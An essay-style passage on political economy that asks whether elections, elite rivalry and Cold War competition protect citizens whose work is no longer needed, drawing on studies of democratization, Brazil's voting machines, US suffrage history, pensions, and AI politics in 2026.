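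Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets to see how many fit the theory that the poor demand redistribution and the elite gives way. Even on a very generous definition, only 55–58% did.

A later version, *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016), runs to 2008. It attributes 42 of the 79 transitions in one dataset, and 36 of the 73 in the other, to conflict over distribution. A transition counted as distributive conflict only if protests by poorer people, or by unions and parties acting for them, either removed the rulers or made repression too damaging to the rulers. Elites led the remaining 37 in each dataset.

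A transition could count as "elite-led" even if crowds protested. Haggard and colleagues put Czechoslovakia's 1989 revolution in this group, presumably because the crowds in Prague were not asking for redistribution. Across the two datasets, they sort most of the elite-led cases by what the elite did. Rival elites ousted the rulers in 15, the rulers began the process themselves in 18, and in 20 the rulers gradually came to respect elections or constitutional limits that they had introduced. Haggard and Kaufman found that some elites gave up power without mass pressure because they expected to design the new institutions to protect their wealth.

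Treisman covers a longer period and examines what rulers intended. Of the 316 episodes in his study, 46 turned out to involve no identifiable democratic reform. Only 3–8% of democratizations probably happened because one part of the elite wanted new voters to help it beat another. Britain's 1884 reform is among them, but there have been almost none since 1963. Compromises between deadlocked groups were more common, at 12–24%. Rulers who chose democracy deliberately were thus more likely to be compromising with an opponent than seeking new voters. This gives less reason to hope that rival elites will recruit people whose work they do not need.

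In 67–85% of cases, however, the rulers made at least one mistake that helped bring about democracy. The Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet called a referendum in 1988 that he was sure he would win. When he lost, he demanded emergency powers, and the other members of the junta refused. In 1848 the French king Louis-Philippe refused to add even 50,000 or 100,000 voters to the electorate, and a revolution removed him.

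Treisman defines a mistake broadly, as any choice that gave a ruler worse odds than another available choice, even if it was sensible given what the ruler knew. With hindsight, one can find a choice like that in the career of almost anyone who has lost power. A second coder did agree that mistakes had contributed in the same 12 of 14 randomly chosen cases. But the study covers only countries that democratized, so we can't use it to estimate how often rulers make similar mistakes and stay in power.

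A ruler's mistake helps the public only if somebody is ready to take advantage of it. Treisman found popular mobilization before 75–84% of democratizations, and in Chile millions of people had to vote against Pinochet before his colleagues could desert him. Citizens without work could also vote against a ruler, if the ruler held a vote and the votes were counted honestly. Rulers would probably make fewer such mistakes if surveillance showed them what people really thought.

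### Parties that live off the state

Rivals may also find that they have more in common with each other than with their supporters. Schmitter observes that West European parties have been losing members, donations and volunteers since the early 1980s. Katz and Mair argued in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy* (1995) that parties had made up for these losses by turning to the state for subsidies, broadcasting time and jobs for their staff.

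Losing an election hurts less if the loser keeps most of these things. Established parties also share an interest in rules that keep newcomers out. Katz and Mair called the result a cartel party. Voters can still choose who governs, but the parties offer them less of a choice and, a little like an oil state, need less of their help between elections.

Koole (1996), in *Cadre, Catch-all or Cartel?*, replied that parties can be close to the state without colluding. Kitschelt (2000), in *Citizens, Politicians, and Party Cartelization*, doubted that party leaders could keep an agreement to collude, because each of them could win votes by breaking it. If all the large parties ignored the unemployed, for instance, one of them or a new party could take up their cause. New parties have entered many European parliaments, which suggests that a cartel has trouble lasting where votes decide who holds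 seats. This does not refute Katz and Mair, who had expected challengers to campaign against the cartel.

### Indonesia and Colombia

Indonesia's parties avoided losing in a simpler way, by sharing cabinet posts. Haggard and colleagues count the country's 1999 transition among those driven by mass protest, which had helped bring down the dictator Suharto the year before. In *Indonesia's Accountability Trap*, Slater (2004) describes how the new president, Abdurrahman Wahid, whose party had won about an eighth of the vote, gave posts to all the large parties. When he began dismissing their ministers, the parties joined forces and removed him. His successor, Megawati Sukarnoputri, brought them back into the cabinet.

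Slater complains that this left voters with nobody to vote for if they disliked the government. A party could do badly in an election and still keep its ministries, and no large party had a reason to expose the failings of the others. Protesters had been essential to removing Suharto, but the parties could divide control of the state among themselves without the protesters' help.

Indonesians have elected their president directly since 2004, and they voted Megawati out in the first such election. Direct elections gave voters back some influence, but winners have continued to bring losers into government. In 2019 President Joko Widodo made Prabowo Subianto, the man he had just defeated, his defense minister. The public has occasionally undone a bargain among the parties. In 2014 parliament abolished direct elections for mayors and governors, and after an outcry the president restored them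 by decree within days.

Colombia's two main parties wrote their bargain into the constitution. Liberals and Conservatives had fought a civil war that killed around 200,000 people, and then both suffered under a military ruler, Gustavo Rojas Pinilla. Under the National Front, which lasted from 1958 to 1974, they alternated the presidency every four years and split seats in Congress and government posts equally. No other party could hold office. Voters approved the plan in a 1957 referendum, the first national vote in which women took part.

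The pact largely ended the killing between the two parties, which greatly benefited ordinary Colombians. But it made their votes worth much less, because voters knew in advance which party would win. Turnout in congressional elections fell from more than two-thirds in 1958 to less than two-fifths in 1964. Linz and Stepan warn in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that a power-sharing pact may shut new groups out of politics if it lasts too long. Colombia, where new guerrilla movements formed in the 1960s, fits this warning well.

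Factions within each party still ran against each other. Rojas returned as a candidate and appealed to the urban poor, whom both parties had neglected. In 1970, when it was the Conservatives' turn to hold the presidency, he ran as a dissident Conservative and officially lost by less than two percentage points. Many of his supporters thought the government had stolen the election, and some of them founded a guerrilla group named after the election's date.

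Rojas's campaign is fairly good evidence for the hopeful view. After the two parties pushed him out, Rojas recruited people with irregular work and little money for their votes. His campaign is also a warning, because the parties in power controlled the vote count.

### When competition leaves few competitors

Rivals can also stop needing the public without making any agreement. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society in which families or groups fight in each generation over a prize such as public money. They can invest in forms of power such as lobbying, connections or weapons. This power decays unless they maintain it. The more power a family or group has compared with the others, the better its chance of winning.

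Players gain most from investing in power when their opponents are about as strong as they are. Two equal players therefore both stay strong, while a player who is far behind gives up. But among many equals, each has such a small chance of winning that extra power is hardly worth adding. Among *N* equals, a little more power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate λ(*N* − 1)/*N*², where λ measures how strongly power affects the result. If λ is 4 and upkeep is 0.3 per unit of power, equality can last among 12 players, for whom the rate is 0.306, but not among 13, for whom it is 0.284.

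In a large society, the only stable outcomes are a dictatorship or rule by a small group. The members of that group may compete as hard as ever, but everyone else has stopped competing. Papazyan calls this competition "unchecked," meaning that nobody outside it intervenes.

The model leaves out coalitions, which weak people usually form and which Papazyan suggests might counteract the result. Equality can also last if the prize grows fast enough as the number of players rises, and it becomes the only stable outcome if players care enough about the distant future. The model is therefore weak evidence that power must end up with a few people, but it shows that fierce rivalry among the powerful need not give anyone a reason to recruit the weak.

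### What makes rivals appeal to the public

Divided elites have reason to appeal to the public when outsiders can settle a contest that insiders cannot. Polish reformers wanted someone who could calm the strikers, and Rojas wanted votes that two parties had stopped competing for. Elites have more reason to make this appeal when they have a lot to lose from defeat. An Indonesian party that expected a ministry whether it won or lost had less reason to seek the public's support.

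Rival elites find a deal more attractive when they fear something worse than losing, as they feared civil war in Colombia. Hermansson's analysis suggests that such deals are fragile when the rivals meet only once, because a side that would rather rule alone gains by breaking its word. Rivals who expect to meet again can punish a breach, most easily when they are few, can see what the others are doing and can keep newcomers out.

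These conditions favor deals between elites in an economy run by a handful of AI companies. Outsiders would have influence only through their votes, and a newcomer would need computing power before it could challenge anyone. A deal would be much harder to keep if many groups had good AI of their own.

### AI's leaders in 2026

The people who run AI companies have recently turned to both the public and each other to some extent. In November 2026 they argued in public about whether humans should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

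Anthropic answered that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that does a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

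This looks like competition for public approval, and it had some effect. Leaders of rival companies all publicly endorsed human control, which critics can cite if the companies act otherwise. But such statements are easy to make, and none of the leaders offered the public any power to enforce them. The companies also still need people as customers and employees, so their concern for public opinion in 2026 is a poor guide to how they would treat people they did not need.

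Several of the same leaders agreed on slowing AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then proposed laws requiring the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The laws would also let the government block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

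David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because industry leaders who agree that everyone should slow down are doing something cartels also do, and a large company can afford testing and paperwork more easily than a new one.

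Supporters of the plan also have a good case. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so even leaders who sincerely worry about safety would need a common rule. The proposed rules would bind the companies that asked for them and give the government a new power over them. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to pace development. Unlike a private agreement, a law also has to pass through Congress, where opponents can see it and change it.

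Publicity has already affected one proposal. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic said the part about state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

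The details of a final law would help to show whether Sacks is right. It would be hard to call the rules a cartel if they applied only to the most powerful models and independent officials enforced them. Letting established companies choose their own inspectors, or making small developers meet the same costs as large ones, would look much more like a cartel. The difference would matter to people without work, because a developer outside the agreement might be the only one with a reason to seek their support.

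## Do contested elections serve voters who produce little?

If elections decide who governs, a party may help people without work simply because they vote. This is hard to test because groups that vote more usually earn more, so a government that treats them well may be doing so for the taxes they pay. The best studies look at times when a group suddenly gained or lost voting power for reasons that had little to do with its work.

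### Brazil's voting machines

Until the late 1990s, Brazilians who could not read well had difficulty voting because they had to write a candidate's name or number on a blank form. In 1998, the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its legislature. About 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. In the average municipality in 1994, roughly a third of the ballots for the state legislature were blank or invalid.

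Brazil then introduced electronic voting machines. Voters typed a number on a telephone-style keypad and saw the candidate's photograph, or a warning if the number matched no candidate. Fewer votes were wasted, which the machine's head designer called "a surprise." The electoral authority had mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply.

In 1998 Brazil had only enough voting machines for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. Turnout was the same, but about 78% of ballots were valid just below it and 90% just above it. The machines made the most difference where many people were illiterate. There was no such gap in 1994 or 2002, when every municipality used the same voting method. In effect, the machines gave the vote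 to about a tenth of Brazil's voters, most of them poorly educated.

Fujiwara compared states to find out whether politicians responded. If 80% of one state's voters live in large municipalities but only 20% of another's do, the first state gets most of its new votes in 1998 and the second in 2002. If the new votes matter, spending on the new voters should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

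Spending on health care followed this pattern. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care, while many richer people pay for private care. A complete switch to the machines raised health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, about a third of its average share. Total spending did not clearly change, so the money came from elsewhere in the budget. The share of babies born underweight to mothers who had not finished primary school fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. Better-educated mothers saw no similar improvement.

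Brazil has only 27 states, so this could be a coincidence, but any other cause would have had to reverse direction at the same election as the results did. The study is unusually good evidence for the hopeful view because the voting machines did not make poorly educated Brazilians more useful to employers or more likely to revolt. Many probably never knew that their earlier votes had not counted. But most of them worked, so the study shows what votes add to the leverage people get from their work, not whether votes would be enough without it.

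### Women and Black Southerners in the United States

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) found that legislators changed their behavior almost immediately afterwards and that local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for campaigners to teach hygiene door to door. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide, and the whole decline was in deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent.

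The children who survived could neither work nor vote, but their mothers could vote on their behalf. Citizens whose work is no longer needed might also benefit from the votes of people who care about them, such as relatives who still have jobs.

Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians later reversed some of women's early gains. In 1921, for example, Congress began funding health care for mothers and infants under the Sheppard-Towner Act, partly because its members feared that women would vote as a bloc. Women ended up voting much as men did, and Congress let the funding lapse in 1929. Politicians may be most generous to new voters before they know how those voters will behave.

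Women's suffrage also did much less for people who still could not vote. The study *Municipal Housekeeping* attributes up to a third of the increase in American school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the constitutional amendment that gave women the vote nationwide. White schools gained far more than Black schools because most Black Southerners still could not vote.

Southern states took the vote away from most Black men in the decades around 1900. Naidu, in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, estimates that disenfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, with no significant change in white schools. Black workers as a group lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, while landowners gained about 12%. Black workers lost this much even though Southern landowners depended heavily on their labor, which is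 evidence against the view that labor leverage matters much more than votes.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave many Black Southerners the vote back by abolishing literacy tests. Officials in several Southern states had used these tests to turn away Black applicants, including many who could read well. In those states, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) tested whether counties with more Black residents then began to receive more state money. They used Southern states without literacy tests to estimate what would have happened if the tests had stayed.

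For each additional 10 percentage points of Black population, a county received about 5% more state money per resident over the next decade and a half. The average county gained 12.4%. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives 16.4%, from a later version of the study. Most state aid to local governments was for schools.

White politicians still controlled nearly all of this money, and some of them had built their careers on segregation. But politicians evidently can want a group's votes without liking the group or sharing its views. Governor George Wallace of Alabama promised "segregation forever" in 1963, but in the 1970s he courted Black voters and crowned a Black homecoming queen at the state university.

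This is the American case closest to that of idle citizens, because machines were replacing Black farm workers across the cotton South in these years. Officials also had reason to fear unrest after years of protests and riots, but Cascio and Washington found much the same result when they allowed for differences in Black political activism, so votes are the likelier explanation. The case is hard to apply to the future mainly because a stronger federal government forced the Southern states to let Black people vote. If a national government stopped holding fair elections, its citizens might have nobody to force it to resume them.

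### Competition and growth in American states

A vote may be worth little where one party always wins. *Political Competition, Policy and Growth* (Besley, Persson and Sturm, 2010) studied 48 American states, including Southern ones that the Democrats had dominated for decades. It measured competition by how far the Democrats' average share of the vote in statewide races was from 50%. It estimates that if a state went from giving one party 80% of the vote to splitting evenly, its income per head would eventually be about 15% higher.

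In their model, a dominant party can rely on loyal voters, so it can adopt policies that benefit its friends and slow the economy. In a closer contest, it needs swing voters, who care more about prosperity. The change from 80% to an even split was associated with state taxes that were lower by about 1% of residents' income, compared with an average of 5.7%. States with more competition also spent more of their budgets on building things such as roads and were more likely to have right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that require workers to join a union.

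This result is mixed for people without work. Growth could pay for better benefits, but lower taxes leave less money for them, and someone who will never have a job gains little from a business moving to her state. Besley and colleagues say that some people can lose from growth and that their model does not show whether competition makes people better off overall.

In the same model, idle citizens have better prospects if many of them are swing voters, because parties would then compete over benefits as they now compete over growth.

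### When more competition makes things worse

More parties do not necessarily mean better services. Chhibber and Nooruddin, in *Do Party Systems Count?*, compared Indian states between 1967 and 1997 and found that those with two main parties provided more public goods than those with several. A party in a two-party contest needs nearly half the votes, so it has to appeal to many social groups. If five parties are running, one might win with 30%, which it can get by giving benefits only to its own supporters.

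If idle citizens made up 30% of voters, they might do well in a contest of this kind, because a party could win by serving only them. If they made up 5%, they would probably be safer with two large parties that provided clinics and clean water for everyone. Indian states differ in many ways besides their parties, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Gottlieb and Kosec (2019), in *The Countervailing Effects of Competition on Public Goods Provision*, followed local governments in Mali over time and found that public goods got worse where competition increased. Competition gives politicians a reason to please voters, but it can also make it harder for them to agree once elected. Gottlieb and Kosec expect the second effect to be stronger where parties are weak and voters cannot easily see what politicians do. They found similar results in other places with weak parties.

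The evidence for selectorate theory, which predicts more public goods where leaders need many supporters, is also disputed. Countries with large winning coalitions usually have other democratic features too, such as a free press, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the theory's main tests did not separate them properly. The tests removed from a measure of democracy everything that coalition size could explain, then controlled only for what remained. As a result, any effect the two shared was attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy in the ordinary way, many of the results disappeared.

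Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied with new tests that separated coalition size from other parts of democracy, and again found that coalition size mattered. The disagreement would matter a great deal to idle citizens if their government kept holding elections but closed newspapers and ignored the courts, and little if the country remained fully democratic.

### Pensioners as idle voters

Pensioners are the largest group of voters who mostly do not work, and they have done very well. Few employers need them and no government expects them to revolt, but they vote in large numbers. According to the US Census Bureau, 76% of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

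The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the federal pension program, helped turn older Americans from the country's most vulnerable age group into its most politically active one. The pension gave them money, time and something to defend. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who depended most on the pension. Pensioners' activity then protected the program, which in turn kept them active.

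In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to Social Security benefits for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected them 96 to 0. Two years later, with the program short of money, Congress raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the change affected nobody who was then over 45. Existing pensioners lost comparatively little, mainly through a six-month delay in a cost-of-living increase and a tax on the benefits of better-off retirees.

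Public pensions are probably the best existing evidence that a democracy will keep supporting people after it stops needing their work. But most pensioners feel that they earned their pensions by paying in. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding Social Security with a payroll tax for this reason, saying that with it "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." A young person who had never found a job could not make the same claim.

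Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them later, and partly because many would otherwise have to support their parents. AI could create similar support for other benefits, since an accountant who expects a machine to replace her in five years has good reason to vote for generous benefits now. This support might weaken once the people who still had work felt sure of keeping it, though by then they might be a minority of voters.

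In the 1983 compromise, Congress found it easiest to cut benefits for people who were not yet receiving them. This suggests that the first people to lose their jobs to AI might win good benefits and keep them, while their children get much less.

### Working-age people on benefits

Working-age people who live on benefits have fared much worse in the same elections. In 1996 the United States replaced its main cash program for poor families with one that had work requirements and, for most adults, a five-year limit on federally funded help. Since 2011 Britain has normally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, but it froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020.

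One reason is that people on these benefits vote less. Campbell found that Americans on welfare took part in politics even less than one would expect from their low incomes and limited education. She blames the demeaning process of proving that they qualified. Free time cannot explain why pensioners vote, since people without jobs have plenty of it too.

The political scientist Joe Soss reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons of Welfare* (1999) by comparing two groups of Americans on benefits. People on the old family welfare program often felt that caseworkers had complete power over them, and learned that complaining was useless. People on federal disability insurance, which they had earned by working, usually found that the agency responded to them. The disability recipients were also more likely to vote, although most of them were out of work too.

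People who become idle might therefore be able to defend themselves in elections if they receive a regular payment as a right. If they have to prove to an official every month that they deserve help, many may stop voting, and politicians will then have less reason to help them. So the design of the first AI-era benefits would affect how well recipients could resist later cuts.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

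The American midterm elections of November 2026 came too early to test how parties treat large numbers of people displaced by AI. In May, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters might react to AI, reported that AI was not among Americans' top 20 concerns. In a Fox News poll that let people name any issue, no more than 1% named AI as the most important.

Politicians proposed correspondingly small measures. Most state bills on AI and jobs limited employers' use of AI to monitor workers or make decisions such as hiring and firing. Democrats tended to favor such limits, while Republicans focused on collecting data and planning for changes in the workforce. No bill in Congress or a state legislature dealt with mass unemployment.

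The AI companies were proposing more than most candidates. OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week without a pay cut and a public wealth fund that AI companies would pay into. Anthropic raised the possibility of taxing computing power. Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York known for his AI policies, proposed less than either company.

This looks a little like an elite competing for public support before the public has asked for anything. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts it will work, because lasting bargains of this kind have usually come from conflict between groups with real power. A company can also withdraw an offer more easily than a government can repeal a popular benefit.

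People in the industry also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favored lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which wanted stronger safeguards. In its campaign against Bores, Leading the Future attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies software to the immigration authorities. The rival factions could compete for votes without offering voters anything on AI.

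Candidates went furthest on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Senator Bernie Sanders and others called for a halt to new ones. Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed their construction. Some of this opposition had more to do with living near a large building than with AI. But it gave people influence that did not depend on their jobs, because a data center needs land, electricity and usually local permission. That influence will be weaker where companies can easily build elsewhere.

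*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a much stronger reaction if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Many people who switch parties in a downturn still have jobs but see friends and neighbors losing theirs. Idle citizens might therefore have the most allies while job losses are still spreading. Unemployment was still low in November, and there was little sign of such a reaction yet.

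Democrats won the midterms, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so its members have not yet had to choose between voters who oppose data centers and companies that want to build them.

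## Did Cold War rivalry win rights and welfare for Western citizens?

In 1965 the US federal government forced Southern states to let Black people vote, after leaving those states alone for most of the previous century. Some historians think it changed course partly because the Soviet Union kept publicizing how white Americans treated Black Americans. Western welfare states also grew a great deal while communism was a serious rival. In both cases, governments may have treated people better because they feared looking worse than a competitor.

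### American racism in the foreign press

In the late 1940s American embassies kept sending home foreign newspaper stories about American racism. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) draws on these reports from State Department files. A paper in Fiji described the lynching of four Black people in Georgia, and one in Shanghai wrote that a country that wanted to lead the world needed "a kind of moral superiority" as well as military power. By 1949 the embassy in Moscow counted racism among the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. Diplomats often dismissed the critics as leftists, but friendly critics were harder to dismiss. A Dutch official told them that racism was the one anti-American theme that worked throughout Europe, and that it worked even better in Asia.

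Foreign visitors sometimes experienced segregation themselves. In 1947 Haiti's agriculture minister, François Georges, traveled to Biloxi, Mississippi, for a conference, but the hotel refused to let him stay or eat with the other guests. He left without attending, and Haitian newspapers asked what Americans meant by democracy.

The US government first tried to improve the country's image without changing much else. Embassy staff wrote articles for local newspapers about the progress Black Americans were making. But the Justice Department also began to tell the Supreme Court that segregation was damaging foreign relations. It made this argument in a housing case in 1948 and then in cases about railway dining cars and universities.

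In December 1952 the US government filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the challenge to segregated public schools. The brief quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson at length. He wrote that the damage racial discrimination did to US foreign relations had grown steadily for six years, and that foreign critics had singled out school segregation. When the Court ruled against segregated schools in May 1954, the Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, broadcast the news to Eastern Europe within an hour.

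These records show that officials took foreign opinion seriously and acted on it, but not that it decided the case. The Court's opinion does not mention the Cold War, and Dudziak makes no claim about why the justices voted as they did. Government lawyers might have opposed segregation on moral grounds and used the Cold War because it made a good argument. Dudziak answers that diplomats were reporting the same worry in internal messages, where they had no judge to persuade.

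### Little Rock and Route 40

In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a white high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower had repeatedly declined to endorse the *Brown* decision, but he sent soldiers to escort the students in. He told television viewers that the country's enemies were gloating over the incident.

The Supreme Court then insisted that Arkansas obey *Brown*, though the plan it upheld admitted very few Black students. Dudziak (1997) argues in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* that the ruling was enough for diplomatic purposes, because foreign critics mainly needed to see that the Constitution promised equality. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

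A legal principle was less likely to satisfy African diplomats, who needed places to eat. As African countries became independent around 1960, their representatives began driving between Washington and the United Nations in New York on Route 40, where nearly all the restaurants served only white customers. One ambassador complained to President John F. Kennedy at their first official meeting. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kennedy got very angry and told an aide, Pedro Sanjuan, to see the governor of Maryland and put a stop to the discrimination. Time's *Troubled Route* reported that Sanjuan also appealed to 200 of the state's civic leaders, whom Kennedy had personally invited.

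The restaurants could have served the diplomats while still turning away Black Americans. In 1947 a presidential committee reported that some places in Washington had done this, refusing foreign officials they took for Black Americans and then serving them on learning that they were foreigners. But Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided that changes made for diplomats had to extend to citizens too. Langbart (2015), an account based on National Archives records, says that he gave his department's full support to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

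Black citizens therefore benefited from the standing of foreign diplomats, because waiters could not tell the two groups apart. Citizens without work could not count on similar protection, because people are unlikely to mistake a diplomat for someone living on benefits, and a government could neglect the unemployed without insulting diplomats.

### When interests converge

Black Americans had been challenging segregated schools in court for a century before they won. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, Bell (1980) explains the timing with the principle that Black people's interest in equality prevails only when it converges with the interests of white people. Some white people opposed segregation on moral grounds, but Bell thinks there were too few to end it.

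Bell suggests that *Brown* served white policymakers by helping the United States compete with communist countries for support in Asia and Africa, and by reassuring Black Americans, including veterans who had come home from the Second World War to discrimination and violence. In 1949 the actor and singer Paul Robeson had called it "unthinkable" that Black Americans would fight the Soviet Union on behalf of their oppressors. Bell also suggests that some white Southerners saw that segregation was holding back industry.

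Only the concern with foreign opinion could have helped people who were neither needed nor feared. A more industrial South would want Black workers, and a government preparing for war would want loyal Black soldiers. In 1948 the labor leader A. Philip Randolph urged Black Americans to use civil disobedience against military segregation. President Harry Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate that year.

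Truman also needed votes. In November 1947 his adviser Clark Clifford had warned him that Black voters might go Republican at the next election, and recommended that Truman go as far as he could on minority rights. Clifford expected Congress to pass little of the program, so he was mainly recommending promises. Truman won some key states in 1948 by so few votes that Black voters in northern cities may have decided the result. This fits the evidence from later decades that politicians responded when Black Southerners regained the vote.

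Black organizations had also done much to create the pressure the government was responding to. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) brought the school cases, and thousands of people wrote to Truman after the lynchings of 1946. Soviet newspapers drew much of their material from the American press, which had more to report when people protested. So it is hard to say what Soviet publicity would have achieved without a domestic movement. I would guess very little, since foreign criticism had the least effect where Black people could not vote.

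Foreign opinion mattered little to some officials. In 1947 Mississippi was preparing to execute two Black boys, both fourteen when the courts sentenced them for killing their white employer. The American embassy in London received 302 letters and petitions on their behalf, and three members of Parliament telegraphed Truman. The governor refused clemency. He did not have to negotiate with foreign governments, and the people who elected him were nearly all white.

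The Cold War also gave segregationists an argument. In *Brown and Red*, Briker and Driver describe how segregationists attacked integration as a communist project and civil rights activists as communist sympathizers, often sincerely. This helped them turn a regional cause into a national one. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore pushed American politics both toward and away from equality, and the State Department's files naturally record more of the push toward it.

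### Rights without jobs

The civil rights laws brought Black Americans much smaller economic gains than legal ones. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom asked for a national minimum wage of $2 an hour and a federal program to train and employ everyone without work. Congress banned discrimination and protected the vote, but it never created a jobs program on that scale. Black unemployment stayed at about twice the white rate for decades.

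One explanation is Bell's principle that courts will not order a remedy that threatens the superior status of middle- and upper-class whites. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court limited judges' power to combine Detroit's mostly Black schools with those of its white suburbs. Well-off whites gave up fairly little when legal segregation ended, but they would have given up more by sharing schools or income.

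This is discouraging for economically idle citizens, who would need money from a rivalry between states more than formal rights.

The government could also protect its reputation by silencing people. In 1947 the NAACP petitioned the United Nations about the treatment of Black Americans. Eleanor Roosevelt, an American delegate who also sat on the NAACP's board, refused to introduce the petition because she thought it would harm the country's reputation. Four years later William Patterson, the leader of the left-wing Civil Rights Congress, presented a petition in Paris that accused the United States of genocide. The State Department seized his passport when he came home. Critics who wanted to redistribute wealth were especially easy to portray as communists, which may be another reason the economic demands made less progress.

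### Fear of revolution in Norway

The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought fear had produced nearly everything that made Western democracies worth living in, including the welfare state. He meant both fear of the poor at home and fear of a communist alternative abroad. The distinction matters because a government with automated police might stop fearing its own poor while still competing with a foreign rival.

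Norway offers evidence that fear of revolution at home led elites to grant workers' rights. Attempts to legislate an eight-hour working day failed in 1909 and 1915. After the Russian Revolution of 1917, radicals took over the Norwegian Labor Party, and in 1919 it joined the Comintern, Moscow's organization for revolutionary parties abroad. Parliament unanimously passed the eight-hour day that year. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) use party papers, parliamentary debates and employers' records to show that conservatives and business owners gave way because they thought a revolution was possible. The head of the main employers' federation admitted that it was abandoning some of its old principles.

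Norway's politicians were making concessions to urban workers who could strike. They had no returning army to reward, because Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War. The concessions stopped when the danger of revolution passed. Parliament adopted an old-age pension law in 1923, as the revolutionary movement was weakening, but never put it into effect. Pensioners had to wait until 1936, when a Labor government pushed through a less generous version. This closely matches what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts about promises made under threat.

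People on poor relief did gain the vote in these years. In 1915 about 4.2% of the population could not vote because they had received relief. Parliament narrowed the ban in 1916, when conservatives still argued that people who chose not to support themselves deserved to lose the vote. In 1919 it abolished the ban without a single opposing vote. Rasmussen and Knutsen found no direct evidence that fear of revolution changed the conservatives' minds. The earlier changes had also made the rule confusing to administer, which may have been reason enough to drop it.

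To see whether Norway was typical, Rasmussen and Knutsen estimated how threatened elites felt in other countries. They used the invitations to the Comintern's first meeting that Leon Trotsky sent to radical groups in January 1919. An invitation suggested to the local elite that Moscow took the country's revolutionaries seriously. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, a summary of their book, Rasmussen and Knutsen report that countries with invited groups then shortened working hours by more than others did. Industrial workers in those countries were also more likely to qualify for unemployment and sickness benefits.

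These results hold after allowing for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, war experience, economic growth and the strength of social democrats. Working hours were still shorter in the invited countries at the end of the Cold War, which Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute mainly to the Communist parties founded after 1919. Invitations are a crude measure, since a country with invited radicals may have had a stronger labor movement in other ways. But together, these results and the Norwegian records are good evidence that fear of revolution produced lasting reforms. They provide much less evidence about competition between states, because Norwegian employers were worried about losing their property, not about how Norway looked beside Russia.

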